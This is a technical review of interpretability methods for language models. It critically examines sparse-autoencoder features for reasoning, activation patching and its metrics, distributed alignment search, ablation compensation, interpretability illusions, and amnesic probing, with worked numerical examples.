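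One feature in Gemma-3-4B fired on a worked calculation of how many stickers Jane has left after giving away four of her seven. It also fired on an account of how someone "comprehensively stocked the break room" with coffee. Both passages describe a procedure in the first person, with words like "first" and "next". When Gemini rewrote the sticker problem without that phrasing but kept the subtraction, the feature did not fire. Other features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

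Ma and colleagues also amplified the top three candidates in Gemma-3-12B at twice each feature's maximum strength. They tested the model on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

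Ma and colleagues summarise these results as minimal changes or degradations, but two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. The steering probably stopped the model from giving usable answers. Testing three features at one strength, without a random direction for comparison, provides little evidence about what the features represent. They treat the experiment as supplementary and argue that even a successful result would be ambiguous. For example, amplifying a feature that encodes only the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and so reconsider its answer.

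### Why a sparsity penalty might favour cues

Ma and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why an SAE might learn the words that accompany reasoning and miss the reasoning itself. They model an activation from reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g .$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $g$ represents everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and another. It has an average squared length of 1 and varies equally along $k-1$ other directions.

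The theorem concerns the code $z$ that minimises $\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where the columns of $W$ are exactly $v_1, \dots, v_k$. These directions are perpendicular, so each entry of the code depends only on the activation's component along its own direction, $x_i = v_i \cdot h$:

$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\big(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0\big).$$

The penalty takes $\lambda/2$ off every component and erases those that are smaller than that. The cue is one component of size $a$, so it survives if $a$ is large enough. The varying part has components of typical size $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, which become smaller as $k$ grows, until the penalty erases nearly all of them. The theorem bounds what remains:

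$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

Suppose the cue and the varying part are equally strong, with $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The code keeps 75% of the cue's strength, or 56% of its squared length. It keeps 15% of the varying part's squared length if that part covers 16 directions, and only 0.24% if it covers 100. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest entries.

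The paper acknowledges that its setting is idealised. It assumes a dictionary that already contains the right directions, all perpendicular to each other. A real SAE has to learn its dictionary, which has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. The setting also assumes that reasoning varies evenly in all $k-1$ directions, which is the hardest case for a sparse code. If a model instead used a few directions at a time, perhaps one for abandoning an approach and another for splitting a problem into cases, each would be large when present and would survive the penalty as the cue does.

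The theorem does not require $v_1$ to represent a word. If the model had a single stable direction for working through a problem, the theorem would predict that an SAE keeps it. The theorem explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that varies across many dimensions, but it is an assumption that reasoning has that form.

### How strict the tests are

Some of the generated counterexamples are debatable. To trigger one feature, Gemini wrote about tourists who must cross a jungle and then a river to reach a temple. Ma and colleagues count this as non-reasoning text, but it is a plan, and *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes planning among five kinds of reasoning it tests for. Some paraphrases also seem to lose reasoning along with the style. One paraphrase stopped a feature from firing that normally fires on step-by-step procedures, but it describes multiplication shortcuts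 in general without working through a calculation. These cases weaken the conclusions about individual features, but they don't explain the sticker example, where the paraphrase keeps the subtraction.

Repeated attempts also make a feature more likely to fail, because ten rounds give Gemini up to 50 chances to find three false positives. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, Gemini would find at least three with a probability of 89%, so even a fairly selective feature would usually fail the false-positive test. But of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% failed within two. At a 10% success rate, the chance of finding three false positives that quickly would be only 7%. The false-negative threshold is also lenient, since a paraphrase counts against a feature only if it reduces the feature's activation almost to zero.

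A more serious gap is that Ma and colleagues do not report a positive control, in which the protocol is run on a feature already known to track an abstract property of text. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the protocol rejects features because they detect only style or because a determined adversary can make any single feature fail. The texts are also only 64 tokens long, which rarely leaves room for both a failed attempt at a problem and the change of approach that follows, so a feature for backtracking might never have become a candidate.

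For the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both reasoning collections. This also supports the negative reading, because features for reasoning in general should have appeared in both lists more often, though the collections also differ in the kinds of problem they contain.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They acknowledge that a feature might respond to a mixture of wording and reasoning, or that many features together might represent reasoning. A group of features could track backtracking reliably even if a paraphrase could stop any one of them from activating. One could test this by applying the same counterexamples to a classifier that takes many features as input.

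### Readable features without learned reasoning

Researchers often take a feature's clear label as a sign that the SAE has found something the model computes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Méloux and colleagues propose the same kind of null model for probes. A language model labelled each sampled feature, then used only the label to judge whether the feature fires on marked tokens in other passages.

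In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across layers. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding. This suggests random layers preserve enough information about which token is present for an SAE to find features that are easy to describe. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

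Heap and colleagues found that one measure, how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, did separate trained networks from random ones. The spread increased with depth in trained models, while features in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Deeper features in trained models therefore respond to more than individual words. But a feature that fires on ten different expressions of hesitation would also have a wide spread, so this measure can't identify reasoning.

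In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In some SAEs they froze the encoder or decoder at random values, and in others they let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's knowledge.

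The restriction on movement is looser than it sounds, because requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, the main model in these experiments, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An SAE with that much freedom can learn a lot, so its high scores are weaker evidence against the metrics than the high scores of the fully frozen versions.

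Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. If a model had features for rare steps in reasoning, an SAE could miss them and still reconstruct the model's activations well.

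Token frequency is an alternative to Ma and colleagues' explanation. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) point out that an SAE is trained on common words and short phrases far more often than on any particular long-range pattern, so it can reduce its error most by memorising them. In a public SAE for GPT-2 small, they estimated that 35–45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

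Their remedy is to add a table with one learned vector for each token $t$:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t).$$

The table supplies the part of the activation that depends only on the current token, so the features can describe context. With this change, fewer than 5% of features fired on any single token shown without context. The SAEs also matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Dooms and Wilhelm rated the new features as more complex, but they hand-scored only 20 per SAE. Repeating the word-insertion test on such an SAE would help show how much of Ma and colleagues' result comes from token memorisation.

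### Good reasoning and complete answers

Word cues are not the only confound. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that separate good reasoning from bad. The data came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many solutions and receives a numerical reward for each. Nagilla and colleagues took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 22.

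They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when the groups form tight, distinct clusters. The score was 0.005 with all the features. It rose to 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separated the groups and projected them into a low-dimensional map. They point out that the selection step itself produced this jump. An SAE trained on ordinary text showed no comparable separation, even after a similar selection.

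The texts differed in obvious ways. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words, respectively. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUC of 0.70. A classifier given the words reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts.

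Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete. Their control makes this less certain, because the text classifier's AUC was still 0.83 after they removed the words that mark structure and final answers. Topic or difficulty could therefore account for much of the difference. The SAE was also poorly trained by usual standards, with 500 steps and batches of 16. It is safer to conclude that wording predicts the reward well enough that a feature could separate the groups without tracking the quality of the reasoning. A stricter test would compare solutions to the same problem, using only complete ones of similar length.

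### Moving features from one prompt to another

All these studies ask what makes a feature fire. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, instead moved features between runs to see whether they change the answer. They gave school maths problems from GSM8K to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. One prompt contained three worked examples before the problem, and the other contained the problem alone. At layer 2 and the last token of the prompt, they replaced a set $S$ of feature values in the plain run with those from the run with examples:

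$$z^{\text{patched}}_i = \begin{cases} z^{\text{examples}}_i & i \in S \\ z^{\text{plain}}_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They decoded the result back into an activation, let the model continue and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. In the larger model, with the larger of two dictionaries, swapping just two features raised the log-probability by more than 3.2, which is roughly a 25-fold increase in probability if the logarithms are natural. In the smaller model, swaps didn't reliably raise the probability and often lowered it.

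Chen and colleagues swapped the features that differed most between the two prompts and, as a baseline, random sets of the same size. In the larger model, the random sets often did better. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is distributed over many moderately active features, which fits the possibility that Ma and colleagues left open.

There are other explanations for the swap's effect. Chen and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, and nothing in that training makes the same feature appear at the same position in each dictionary. If the swap matched features by their number, it may have added largely arbitrary directions. The worked examples also show the model what an answer should look like, which could raise the probability of a correct number without improving reasoning. And at the last token of the prompt, the model has not yet written any reasoning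 of its own. Swapping in features from a prompt with three examples of a different task would help isolate what the worked solutions contribute.

### Features of whole passages

If features track individual words because an SAE reconstructs one token at a time, training it on longer stretches of text might help. Wang and colleagues averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B-Base at layer 21 over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They trained one SAE, Mean-Chunk, to reconstruct each chunk's average, and another, Cross-Chunk, to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the language model had processed separately. They trained a third to do both. For comparison, they trained two token-level SAEs on the same billion tokens.

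Wang and colleagues tested the SAEs on five kinds of reasoning: causal explanation, planning, backtracking, reasoning from an assumption, and generalising from examples. A language model wrote 500 passages of each kind. They used 400 passages of each kind to choose one feature per kind for each SAE, and set each feature's threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of ordinary documents. For each of the remaining 100 passages per kind, the language model wrote two new versions. One kept the reasoning but dropped the words typical of it, and the other kept typical words and the topic but dropped the reasoning.

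The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of passages that contained backtracking without its usual words, while the two token-level SAEs each detected under 5%. Topic alone is an unlikely explanation, because the feature and threshold were also chosen to exclude other kinds of reasoning and ordinary text. This is the best evidence so far that an SAE feature can detect a pattern of reasoning across different wordings.

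However, the comparison puts the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage. The rewritten passages without reasoning had to include words that had triggered those SAEs' features, and the passages with reasoning had to avoid them, but nobody chose words to mislead the chunk-level features. Wang and colleagues defend the design by arguing that a useful detector should find reasoning that lacks familiar words.

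Their overall score is the average of how often a feature detects reasoning without the cues and how often it does not fire on cues without the reasoning. A detector that always fires or never fires would score 50%. The token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. Three versions of the combined chunk-level SAE scored higher, between 59.2% and 64.0%, but that is still far from reliable detection.

These features also describe what a passage is about, which may differ from what the model is doing. A story about hikers who turn back at a blocked path contains backtracking, but a model can represent that event without reconsidering any step of its own. Averaging over a chunk also loses the exact token position. To connect such a feature with the model's reasoning, researchers would have to record it while the model solves problems, test it on counterexamples designed to make it fail, and then check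 whether changing it alters the model's next step.

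## What interventions on activations add, and where they mislead

Unlike probe scores and feature activity, interventions can provide evidence at the second of Pearl's levels. Their results still depend on what the researcher substitutes for the original activation, how the researcher scores the output, and how the change affects the rest of the model.

### A patching experiment step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe how to set up and score a patching experiment. If the experiment tracks the answer 80, the earlier prompt "tungsten plus carbon" (80) is the "clean" one and "iron plus carbon" (32) is the "corrupted" one. The researcher copies an activation, such as the one from layer 12 at the last token of "tungsten", from the clean run (the source) to the matching site in the corrupted run (the target).

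A common metric is the logit difference, $M = \text{logit}(80) - \text{logit}(32)$. To compare sites, researchers often rescale it so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1:

$$e = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

With some invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Run | Logit of 80 | Logit of 32 | $M$ | Normalised effect |
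|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 7.0 | 10.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, patched at layer 12 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Corrupted, patched at another site | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.43 |

The patch at layer 12 recovers 80% of the logit difference. The patch at the other site seems to recover 43%, but it makes the correct answer less likely. It damages the model, which lowers the logit for "32" more because that logit started higher. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and recommend checking the two logits separately.

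Probability and accuracy have their own problems as metrics. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy changes only when the top answer does, so it can miss several components that each contribute a little. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

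Patching can find only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can show where the model distinguishes the two politicians. It will miss the components that make the model answer with a country, because that part of the task is the same in both prompts.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends swapping tokens instead, and gives tentative evidence that some kinds of corruption push the model into states outside its normal range. It also shows that the choice of metric and corruption can change which components seem to matter.

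### Sufficiency and necessity

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these procedures denoising and noising, and show that they can give different results. Suppose a component C depends on two earlier components, A and B:

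| Circuit | Restoring A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupting A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| C needs only one of A and B | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

Addition is like the case where C needs both. If the corrupted prompt is "iron plus oxygen", the answer is 26 + 8 = 34. If the model adds, restoring only the activation for tungsten should make it answer 74 + 8 = 82. A metric that compares only 80 with 34 would miss that answer.

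A successful restoration also shows little about where the model computed the answer. At the extreme, patching the top cell of the last column always restores the answer, because the model predicts directly from that cell. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output alone restores the answer, although the head and both embeddings are also necessary. To check a proposed circuit, researchers can corrupt everything outside it and see whether the model still behaves normally.

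### Testing for a named variable

Copying a whole activation from one run to another moves everything it contains. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a more specific test based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. In this test, the researcher writes down an algorithm, assigns each of its variables to part of an activation, and uses it to predict what should happen when one of those parts changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the theory as a foundation for interpretability.

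For example, an algorithm for the tungsten question might store the two atomic numbers as $n_1$ and $n_2$ and then add them. The researcher runs the model on "tungsten plus carbon" (the target) and replaces only the part of its activations assigned to $n_1$ with the same part from "iron plus oxygen" (the source). The algorithm predicts 26 + 6 = 32, which is not the answer to either prompt. This patch is an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the patched model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

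A variable may be spread over many entries of an activation, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it. DAS learns an orthogonal matrix $W$ that rotates the activation, swaps the first few rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back:

$$h' = W^\top\big[(I-D)\,W h_{\text{target}} + D\,W h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $D$ selects the coordinates to swap. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts $W$ until the patched model gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. If the variable occupies a single direction $v$ of length one, the formula reduces to

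$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}})\, v .$$

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on small networks that take four vectors and output whether $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. The proposed algorithm computes each equality and then compares the two results. If all four vectors are equal in the target, and $x_1$ differs from $x_2$ in the source, replacing the target's left-hand equality with the source's should change the answer from true to false. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a three-layer network. With linear maps such as $W$, accuracy for the two equalities fell substantially in the third layer, so the variables seemed to be in the earlier layers.

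DAS provides better evidence than a probe that the model uses the information, because it scores the model's behaviour instead of a separate classifier's predictions. But DAS also has parameters to fit, and fitting them to the desired behaviour introduces some of the same risks as fitting a probe.

### Activations the model would not produce

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how patching part of an activation can create a state that never occurs naturally. Their argument uses simple geometry. Suppose the natural activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the disc's centre, two of them are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Patching the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ into $(r, 0)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. The same can happen with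 any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations for three methods: patching along a difference of means, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and a variant of DAS. All three produced activations that measurably differed from the natural ones. The deviation may not matter. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, any deviation $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ doesn't change the result. A harmful deviation activates a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use. The model might then give the expected answer for the wrong reason, or the change might affect its behaviour only in untested situations.

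Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations to the training of DAS. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They present it as a first step because the penalty discourages harmless deviations as well as harmful ones.

Steering is especially likely to create unnatural activations, because it often needs very large multipliers to have an effect. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose that this is partly because each layer tends to undo some of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add, and in five of the seven open model families they tested, the average was about −0.2. The pattern emerged during training. Using interventions, they also found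 that a layer adjusts how strongly it corrects in response to the previous layer's output.

If both layers add vectors of the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the later one removes a fifth of what the earlier one added. When a layer removes a share $k$ of a steering vector, the researcher must multiply the vector by $1/(1-k)$ to compensate. This factor is only 1.25 for $k = 0.2$, and a factor of ten would require $k = 0.9$. Patrawala and colleagues found a set of directions in which the correction was about one for one, so their explanation could hold for steering vectors that lie mostly in those directions. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, which patching studies often use, so GPT-2's response to an intervention may be a poor guide to other models.

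### Compensation after an ablation

Ablation can mislead because other parts of the model may take over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer's attention or MLP at the last position with its output on other prompts. They then compared two measures of the layer's importance:

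- The **direct effect** is what the layer's own output contributes to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. They calculated it in much the same way as the logit lens.
- The **total effect** is the change in that logit when later layers are free to respond to the ablation.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the ablated layer's direct effect, although the ablation should also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an attention layer contributes 2.0 to the logit and later layers make up 1.4, the ablation lowers the logit by only 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

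The compensation had two sources. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. An MLP that responds to a strong answer has less to counteract once the answer weakens, so the change in the MLPs does not require a backup copy of the missing information.

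Researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding backups in a model they had trained without dropout. They warn that a small drop after an ablation does not show that a component is unimportant, and suggest that more important components may be more robust to ablation. Measuring the component's direct effect as well, or ablating the suspected backup at the same time, can reveal a contribution that a single ablation hides.

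### Averages that hide opposite effects

An intervention's average effect over many prompts may differ from its effect on most of them. Suppose a steering vector raises the logit difference by 2 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average change is +1.1, which suggests that the vector works, although it has the opposite of the intended effect on almost a third of prompts.

The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In one, steering vectors had the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on a significant share of the examples. The other is from the indirect object task, in which a model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to a café. John gave the menu to". An SAE feature seemed important for the task as a whole but was involved only when the names came in one of the two orders.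 The post recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean, but cautions that testing one subgroup after another to explain the variance can produce chance findings.

### A direction that works without being used

An intervention can also produce exactly the expected behaviour through a direction that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output:

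$$h = x\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad y = (0, 2, 1) \cdot h = x .$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first also varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second is always zero, although the output would respond if it changed. Now take $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units and leaves out the third, and patch along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

$$h' = (1,0,1) + \left(\tfrac{5}{\sqrt2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad y = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5 .$$

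The output is 5, as it would be if the patch had replaced the stored input, but the third unit still stores 1. The patch used a difference in the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second unit.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier identified attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers that use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in this MLP and in the residual stream. They mainly measured what share of the normal logit difference between the two names the patch removed. A share over 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

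| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction in the MLP had a large effect, whereas replacing the whole activation had none in the intended direction. Most of the single direction's effect depended on a component that is not passed to later layers. GPT-2's MLP maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so changes along at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect the illusion to be common in MLPs that lie between two components exchanging information. They also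 argue that it explains why methods for editing facts can succeed in layers that don't store the fact.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. They applied it to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the faithful one. Its direction splits into a disconnected part and a remainder:

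$$(0,0,1) = (0,-0.4,0.8) + (0,0.4,0.2).$$

Patching with the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 and preserves only 20% of the effect, so the faithful direction also counts as an illusion by this standard.

However, the patching formula assumes a vector of length one, and that calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. The rescaled remainder is $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, and patching along it gives 5. The illusory direction gives the same result, because its remainder points the same way. With only one output, the toy network can't show whether the test distinguishes faithful directions from illusory ones. The GPT-2 results are more informative, because the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect and the one in the MLP did not.

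Wu and colleagues also question whether the MLP contained anything to explain. They regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find structure, and show that the other metric, the fraction of the logit difference removed, can exaggerate a patch's effect. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their metric by arguing that several components often share a task, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

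Both groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues consider any such effect a fact about how the network represents information. That view is reasonable if the aim is to control the model, but an explanation of how the model normally solves the task should involve a pathway it normally uses.

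### Several explanations for one network

Several explanations may fit even perfect results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for an exhaustive check of possible explanations. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. It contained 85 circuits (subsets of its units and connections) that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates.

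They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for units that could implement the algorithms' variables. They found 159 different mappings with 100% interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Interchange interventions therefore could not determine which algorithm the network used or which units implemented it.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not make the interpretation unique. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

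These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a unit that has no effect. The finding that two distinct algorithms fit equally well is more serious. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears there. They also point out that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the goal is only to predict or control a model's behaviour.

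Sutter and colleagues proved that if methods like DAS may use any invertible map in place of the rotation $W$, however complicated, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. They assume that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output, that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the set of possible inputs is countable, which is true of text.

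The idea resembles Pimentel and colleagues' argument about mutual information. If an activation identifies the whole input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from it and then produce an activation that leads to the required output. The algorithm's computation then happens in the map, and the network only has to turn the new activation into the output.

Sutter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. They used invertible neural networks in place of $W$ and tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the network that compares equalities, the drop in the third layer disappeared, so the apparent location of the variables had depended on allowing only linear maps.

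A linear map may miss a variable that the model stores in a nonlinear form, while an unrestricted map can find a variable that the model never computes. During training, linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's progress on the task more closely. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear maps, but say they cannot justify the intuition formally.

Testing on new material helps expose the problem. When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible maps failed on the test sentences, which suggests that they had memorised the names. A comparison with a network that has random weights also exposes the problem. Neither check can show that an explanation is unique, because Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations that all fit the same trained network perfectly.

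### What a controlled intervention supports

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for patching studies that covers many of these problems. Among other things, reviewers should check that the corrupted prompts are realistic and change the model's behaviour, and that the study measures clean and corrupted baselines before patching. They should also reproduce some of the results, try other metrics, prompts and kinds of corruption, and look for redundant components.

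For the tungsten question, a good study might use DAS to find a subspace for the first atomic number at layer 12, then test it on elements not used in the search. Swapping this subspace might, for example, produce the predicted sum in 85% of cases, compared with 3% for a random subspace of the same size and 2% for the same procedure on a model with random weights. The study would also need to check that the altered activations resemble natural ones and that the effect doesn't depend on a part of the subspace that later layers cannot read.

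Such a result would show that, on questions of this form, changing this subspace changes the model's answer as changing the first atomic number would, far more often than the baselines do. The model might still have other ways of reaching the answer, and it might not use the same subspace when the question is a word problem.

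## Experiments that measure decodability and causal effect together

Decodability could be a useful guide to causal use without proving it. Researchers have tested how good a guide it is by measuring both in the same network, first for grammar and later for truthfulness, SAE features and single neurons.

### Removing what a probe has found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained probes for six linguistic properties on BERT's final layer, then deleted what the probes had found and measured how well BERT still predicted words. To delete a property, they trained a linear classifier for it, removed the directions that the classifier used, trained another on what remained, and continued until no classifier could beat guessing the most common label. This procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), amounts to

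$$h' = P_k \cdots P_2 P_1 h, \qquad W_i P_i = 0,$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights of classifier $i$, and $P_i$ keeps only the part of the activation that this classifier ignores. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict and got about 94% right before any removal.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
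|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

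Probes found phrase boundaries easily, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Removing any of the other properties hurt them more than removing random directions did. In a version of the experiment that hid the word to be predicted, removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. This difference makes sense, because there are few determiners to choose from but thousands of nouns.

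Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance, and report a rank correlation of under 0.1. That result depends heavily on how one scores the probes. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would score 86%. Scoring each probe by its gain over that baseline gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, because it shows directly that a probe can succeed on information that the next step doesn't need.

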